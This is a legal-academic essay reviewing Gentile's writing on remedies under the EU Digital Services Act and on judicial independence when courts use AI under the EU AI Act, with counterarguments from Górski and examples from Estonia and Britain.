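Article 47 obliges member states to give Ana access to a court, even when her opponent is a private company. Gentile asks whether the article should also bind the platform when it handles Ana's complaint. If it did, the same standards would apply online and offline, and users would have stronger protection. But the platform could hardly meet the requirement of independence, and companies would take over part of the role of courts, which Gentile fears could weaken judicial protection.

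The alternative is to treat the DSA's procedural rights as separate from Article 47. The wording supports this, since the DSA refers to Article 47 only in connection with courts and public authorities. Gentile also notes that banks and traders handle customer complaints without being subject to Article 47. She worries that most users will never go to court, so a platform's decision will often be final. Over many such decisions, platforms would help determine what freedom of expression means in practice.

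She leaves the choice to future litigation, but the second reading is more convincing. If the DSA imposed a duty that platforms cannot fulfil, either they would have to hand all complaints to outsiders or courts would come to accept a weaker idea of independence, which could spread to other cases. Courts can still interpret the DSA's duties in light of the Charter, as the Court of Justice did with data protection law in *Google Spain*.

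De Gregorio and Demková consider remedies across several EU laws together and treat internal complaints as an early step in a sequence that ends in court. The Court of Justice allows states to require people to complain to an authority before they sue, provided that this does not cause too much delay or expense. On this view, a platform's complaint system can fall short of Article 47 as long as the later steps make up for it. This argument is less convincing in practice, because few users are likely to reach those steps.

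De Gregorio and Demková also show that having more remedies can make matters worse. Ana could take her dispute with the platform to a settlement body, complain to the Digital Services Coordinator that the platform ignored its duties under the DSA, and complain to a data protection authority if an algorithm alone decided to remove her video. De Gregorio and Demková want clearer rules on how these bodies work together. Without such rules, Ana may have to pursue three procedures over one video, each with its own deadlines, and could get contradictory results.

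## AI in courts under the EU AI Act

Ana can take her dispute with the platform to court because a court is independent of the platform. But if judges rely on software, their independence also depends on who controls that software. In August 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal, Gentile raised this problem in *AI in the courtroom and judicial independence*.

### How software could influence a judge

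Gentile starts from the Polish retirement cases, in which the Court of Justice objected to rules that could put even indirect pressure on judges. She applies the same standard to bringing AI into the courts, because that is also a judicial reform. Some of the risks she lists are old. A government could cut judges' pay, which would expose them to corruption, or cut court budgets, which would leave each judge with more work. It could also make judges liable for harm that an AI system causes, and a judge who might have to pay damages for departing from the software's recommendation has a strong reason to follow it.

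The newer risks come from control over the training data, the design of the system and the data centres that courts use. Suppose a justice ministry commissions a tool to draft asylum judgments, and has it trained without data from the years when courts most often ruled against the government. The drafts would lean towards refusal even though no official had contacted a judge. The ministry could get a similar result by designing the tool to treat certain facts as important.

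Courts will also need people who understand the AI system. They can train judges, hire technicians or do both, and Gentile argues that technicians would also need guarantees of independence. She suggests that the judge and the technician should share liability for damage, but adds that liability rules must not become a means of influencing judges. Any rule that makes judges liable would probably carry some risk of influencing them.

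Two features of the proposal particularly worried Gentile. The first was who could be a provider, the person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. The proposal allowed public authorities to be providers, but Gentile thought the government or parliament should never be the provider of a court's system. A private provider would also have to be free from their influence, and a foreign one might expose a court to surveillance by another state. The second was the number of bodies that would oversee high-risk systems. Some of these bodies, she wrote, had no duty to be independent.

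### Which court tools are high-risk

The Act as adopted in 2024 keeps the category she discussed. Under point 8 of Annex III, a system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. High-risk systems must meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight.

Gentile was unsure whether this wording covered a tool that only searches case law. Article 6(3), which was not in the proposal, makes it less likely that such a tool counts as high-risk. Under that article, a system listed in Annex III is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for an assessment. The provider makes this judgment itself, though it must document its reasons and register the system. A company could easily describe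 a search tool as preparatory, even though the tool would influence the outcome of a case if it failed to show a decisive precedent.

Recital 61 excludes purely ancillary work such as anonymising judgments. It also states that AI may support judges but that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding by themselves, and no article of the Act expressly bans an AI judge. Stolper (2026), in *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6*, considers that an autonomous AI judge might conflict with the GDPR and with the duty of human oversight in Article 14 of the Act.

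Gentile includes software that assigns cases to judges among the uses of AI in courts, but it seems to fall outside point 8 because it is not used to research or apply the law. From her point of view this is a serious gap, because someone who can steer a case to a sympathetic judge does not need to influence how that judge reasons.

General chatbots raise a different difficulty because whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose, and chatbot makers do not normally intend their products for judges. UNODC's *AI the future that is already here*, a post by the UN's crime office, describes a European judge who nevertheless used ChatGPT in a 2024 judgment to estimate how long solar panels last. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. A court that lets its judges use a chatbot to assess evidence might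 therefore become a provider without realizing it.

### Providers and overseers

The final Act does not follow Gentile's view of who should be a provider. Public authorities, including justice ministries, can still be providers. ECBA (2025), an association of European criminal lawyers, reports that Italy's Ministry of Justice has developed AI tools for legal analysis. The Act also lets providers of AI systems for courts check their own compliance without an outside body, so a ministry can design a tool for judges and then certify it.

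Foreign providers have the same duties as European ones and must appoint a representative in the EU. This gives the authorities someone to hold responsible, but it does not prevent a foreign government from demanding data from a company in its territory. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, goes further in its guidelines on generative AI and calls for the public authority that runs the judiciary's IT to have exclusive control of data and infrastructure. That would take control away from foreign companies, but where the authority belongs to the justice ministry, it would give the government more control. Popotas (2026), in *AI and Judicial Independence*, treats control over datasets and over how courts introduce AI as a matter of judicial independence in its own right, which implies that the courts themselves should have that control.

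The Act has largely met Gentile's concern about the independence of overseers. She wrote that the proposal did not require independence of national authorities or of notified bodies, the organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they reach the market. She was partly mistaken about notified bodies, because the proposal did require them to be independent of the provider. They also have no role in court systems, since those providers check their own systems. Article 70 now requires national authorities to exercise their powers "independently, impartially and without bias". Article 74(8) is stricter for courts, where the overseer must be a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions, which include taking no instructions from anyone. Its supervision may not affect the independence of judges or interfere with their judicial work.

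An independent overseer can demand the training data and find out that the asylum tool's developers left out certain years. It cannot tell a judge to decide a case differently, and it has no power over judges' pay and liability or over court budgets. On those subjects, judges still depend on Article 19(1) of the Treaty and its case law. In a Romanian case in 2021, for example, the Court of Justice held that states may make judges personally liable for judicial errors only in exceptional cases.

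### Remedies and dates

Suppose an asylum seeker loses their case and suspects that the judge copied the software's draft. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on the output of a high-risk system has legal effects and, in their view, harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The court, as the system's user, would have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the asylum seeker has no right to an explanation under this article if the provider has successfully classified the tool as preparatory. The judge might also reply that the decision was based on the file, not the draft, which would be as hard to disprove as the Wisconsin judge's statement about Loomis's risk score.

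Article 85 allows anyone to complain to the overseer that someone has breached the Act. The overseer must take the complaint into account, but the article gives the complainant no right to a decision, whereas the GDPR lets people sue an authority that ignores them. An appeal remains the only way to change a court's judgment.

The duties for high-risk systems in courts were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because the technical standards were not ready. Systems for public authorities that are already in use by then have until August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly. The Omnibus also postponed the rules that define a high-risk system, so the right to an explanation under Article 86, which was not postponed, will probably have little effect before December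 2027.

### Is this only ordinary influence?

Górski (2023), in *Why a Human Court?*, quotes Gentile's sentence about data centres, training data and design, and disagrees with it. He argues that independence means that nobody interferes with a decision, not that the decision is unrelated to the data behind it. Human judges, he says, are also "programmed" by their legal education, background, prejudices and the databases they search. A government can exert undue influence by manipulating either an algorithm or judicial appointments, and in his view the law can guard against both. He thinks AI might even be more transparent than human judges, because experts can check a dataset but nobody can look into a judge's mind.

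Górski identifies nine elements of a fair trial and finds that AI would speed up proceedings, make no difference to legal aid and be no worse for independence. He finds that it would fail on fairness, because a court has to examine each side's arguments and evidence properly. He therefore does not defend AI judges, and he disagrees with Gentile only about independence.

The University of Essex lists a 2026 work by Gentile on this problem, *Squaring the Circle? Reconciling Artificial Justice and Judicial Independence in the EU*. Her 2022 essay already contains part of an answer to Górski. It relies on the test of appearances from the Polish cases, under which reasonable doubt about independence is enough to fail. Górski is right that the same test applies to software and to appointments, but it is demanding, and a justice ministry that designs and certifies its own tool for judges would have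 trouble passing it. His argument shows that safeguards could solve the problem, but the Act supplies only some of them.

His comparison also leaves out ways in which software differs from a biased judge. A judge's prejudices affect that judge's cases, and a party can appeal to other judges who may not share them. If every court in a country uses the same drafting tool, a bias in it affects all their cases, and the appeal judges may be reading drafts from the same tool. The argument about transparency is even weaker. Companies often keep their training data secret, and although the Act lets the overseer demand it, the losing party cannot. Even with the data, an expert who read millions of documents would not learn from them why a language model favoured one side.

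Someone also has to operate Górski's safeguards. The Act requires courts that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and the obvious candidates are the judges who use the systems. *Judges-in-the-loop?* (2026) examines the skills, motivations and biases that judges would bring to this role and concludes that the task is too big for them alone. Gentile's point about technicians is therefore relevant again, because the Act does not protect their independence.

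### Slow courts

In her Handbook chapter, Gentile asks whether AI is worth these risks. She describes two crises, one of efficiency, because courts are slow and expensive, and one of contestation, because politicians and newspapers attack judges as enemies of the people. Supporters of court technology, such as the British author Richard Susskind, hope it will help with the first. People could file claims from home and perhaps get an initial decision from an algorithm. China has used "smart courts" for small civil claims since 2019, and they have reportedly reduced the backlog.

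Gentile argues that software that organises files is almost impossible to separate from software that decides cases, though many people would accept only the first. Her example is the virtual hearing, which looks like an administrative matter but may change how a judge perceives the parties. The evidence she cites comes from remote teaching and video conferences, not trials, so it is only suggestive, and case allocation would have been a better example.

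*Algorithms, Rule of Law, and the Future of Justice* (Cantero Gamito and Gentile, 2023) reports on a workshop in Tartu with Estonian judges, officials and academics. Estonia's Ministry of Justice was not developing an AI judge, although newspapers had once advertised the country as the first with robot judges. The country had an electronic filing system and a Court Information System that registers cases, assigns them to judges, issues summonses and publishes judgments. Over five years, the average length of civil proceedings fell from 156 days to 99.

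Representatives of the Supreme Court were pleased that the software had taken over repetitive work, leaving judges more time for complex cases. Some judges in the lower courts, whose workload is very different, found paper more efficient because the system kept breaking down. One participant said that digitalisation puts a kind of peer pressure on judges that affects their decisions. Cantero Gamito and Gentile recommend building reliable infrastructure first and involving judges, lawyers and the public in designing and testing it.

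The Estonian figures count against the broader version of Gentile's argument. They come from a government factsheet and do not prove that the software caused the improvement, but they suggest that fairly simple tools can make courts faster. They provide little evidence about AI that drafts or decides, which Estonia was not using. But the Estonian system also assigns cases, which supports her view that administrative software can affect judicial independence.

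Gentile's argument about cost is mostly about Britain, where the government spent heavily on digital courts while it cut legal aid, and the programme then fell behind schedule. People were paying for a benefit they had not yet received, and those without good internet access might never receive it. She goes too far in inferring that the government cut legal aid to finance the technology, since the main cuts took effect in 2013, about three years before the court reform programme began. Her point about priorities does not depend on that inference, because a faster court is of little use to someone who cannot afford a lawyer.

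Procurement is a related problem. In a 2023 interview, Gentile said that Britain had chosen private partners for court technology under rules that focus on value for money, and that fairness and accessibility should count as well. Victoria Sharp, a senior English judge, has since made a similar point. Rozenberg reports in *Intelligence v Independence* that she fears managerial objectives will come before the judiciary's constitutional role if courts buy and evaluate AI mainly as a way to become more efficient.

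### Public hostility to judges

Gentile accepts that algorithms could make rulings more predictable but thinks the harm would outweigh the benefit. Predictability might reduce any criticism judges attract for reading rights broadly, but standardised rulings may overlook what is unusual about a case. Courts that follow past patterns may also fail to adapt the law to new kinds of power, as the unpredictable judgment in *Google Spain* did. A government would also find it easier to control courts whose rulings it could foresee. This is a good argument against software that decides cases, but it applies less to software that shows judges how others have ruled and leaves them free to differ.

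People would still contest judgments if courts used AI. Gentile compares AI with the video assistant referee in football, which was meant to end arguments about refereeing but gave fans and managers something new to argue about. Losing parties in an AI-assisted court would want to know how the system reached its result, and if nobody could tell them, they would trust the court less. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court of Justice raised a similar concern about self-learning systems. At the workshop in Tartu, an Estonian Supreme Court judge objected that human judges are "black boxes" too, but most participants answered that a judge can at least give reasons.

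The last loss is the human hearing, where people who go to court have traditionally faced a person who can understand their situation. Gentile doubts that courts would keep their authority without it. Her evidence on public trust is thin, since the studies she cites are about subjects such as news and medicine, and some are inconclusive.

### Which arguments have aged

Gentile limits her point about opacity to "current technology", and AI has improved greatly since she wrote the chapter. The claim that AI cannot deal with the particulars of a case is now much weaker, because language models can read a whole case file and respond to each party's arguments. Academics in Tartu doubted that a system built on yes-or-no logic could handle legal nuance, and that objection is also much weaker now. So is Górski's argument about fairness. He thought an AI judge was unlikely to recognise when criticism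 of a public figure goes beyond acceptable exaggeration, but current models can discuss such questions in detail.

Accuracy has improved too, but people still rely on AI carelessly. In *Judge Dread?*, Suttle (2026) cites a database of 1,598 cases in which lawyers or litigants submitted AI-drafted documents with invented sources. Suttle still thinks judicial AI could be closer than expected. The database counts cases in which people failed to check AI output, so it doesn't measure how often current models make mistakes.

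AI decisions are still opaque, though in a different way. A model can now write reasons as fluent as a judge's, so the Tartu participants' answer about black boxes is no longer sufficient. But these reasons may not be what produced the result. A losing party could challenge them on appeal, as with any judgment, and still not discover that the training data was biased.

The arguments about control, money and legitimacy do not depend on how good the models are. A ministry that provides the courts' software can influence the courts just as easily if the software is excellent, and perhaps more easily, because judges will have less reason to question it. Better code also does not give the people who wrote it a constitutional mandate. In *Human Law, Human Lawyers and the Emerging AI Faith*, Gentile (2024) argues that human law draws its authority from constitutional procedures, whereas the authority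 of what she calls artificial law is a mixture of law, data, code and the people who wrote the code.

Recent writers increasingly focus on whether AI adjudication would be legitimate. In *Justice Not Found*, Paar (2026) grants that AI can sound like a judge but questions whether it should be one. Writing about construction disputes in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*, Meliniotis (2026) argues that the real issue is whether an algorithm can ever meet the conditions of legitimate adjudication. He regards adjudication as a human practice of responsible judgment.

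A human judge probably matters more in some cases than in others. In the 2023 interview, Gentile acknowledged that courts with a backlog of minor disputes might benefit from letting algorithms resolve them, but she was more concerned about cases that affect fundamental rights, such as criminal trials. Someone waiting a year for an unpaid invoice may well prefer a quick decision from a machine, provided that a judge will hear an appeal, while a defendant facing prison has far more reason to insist on a human judge from the start.
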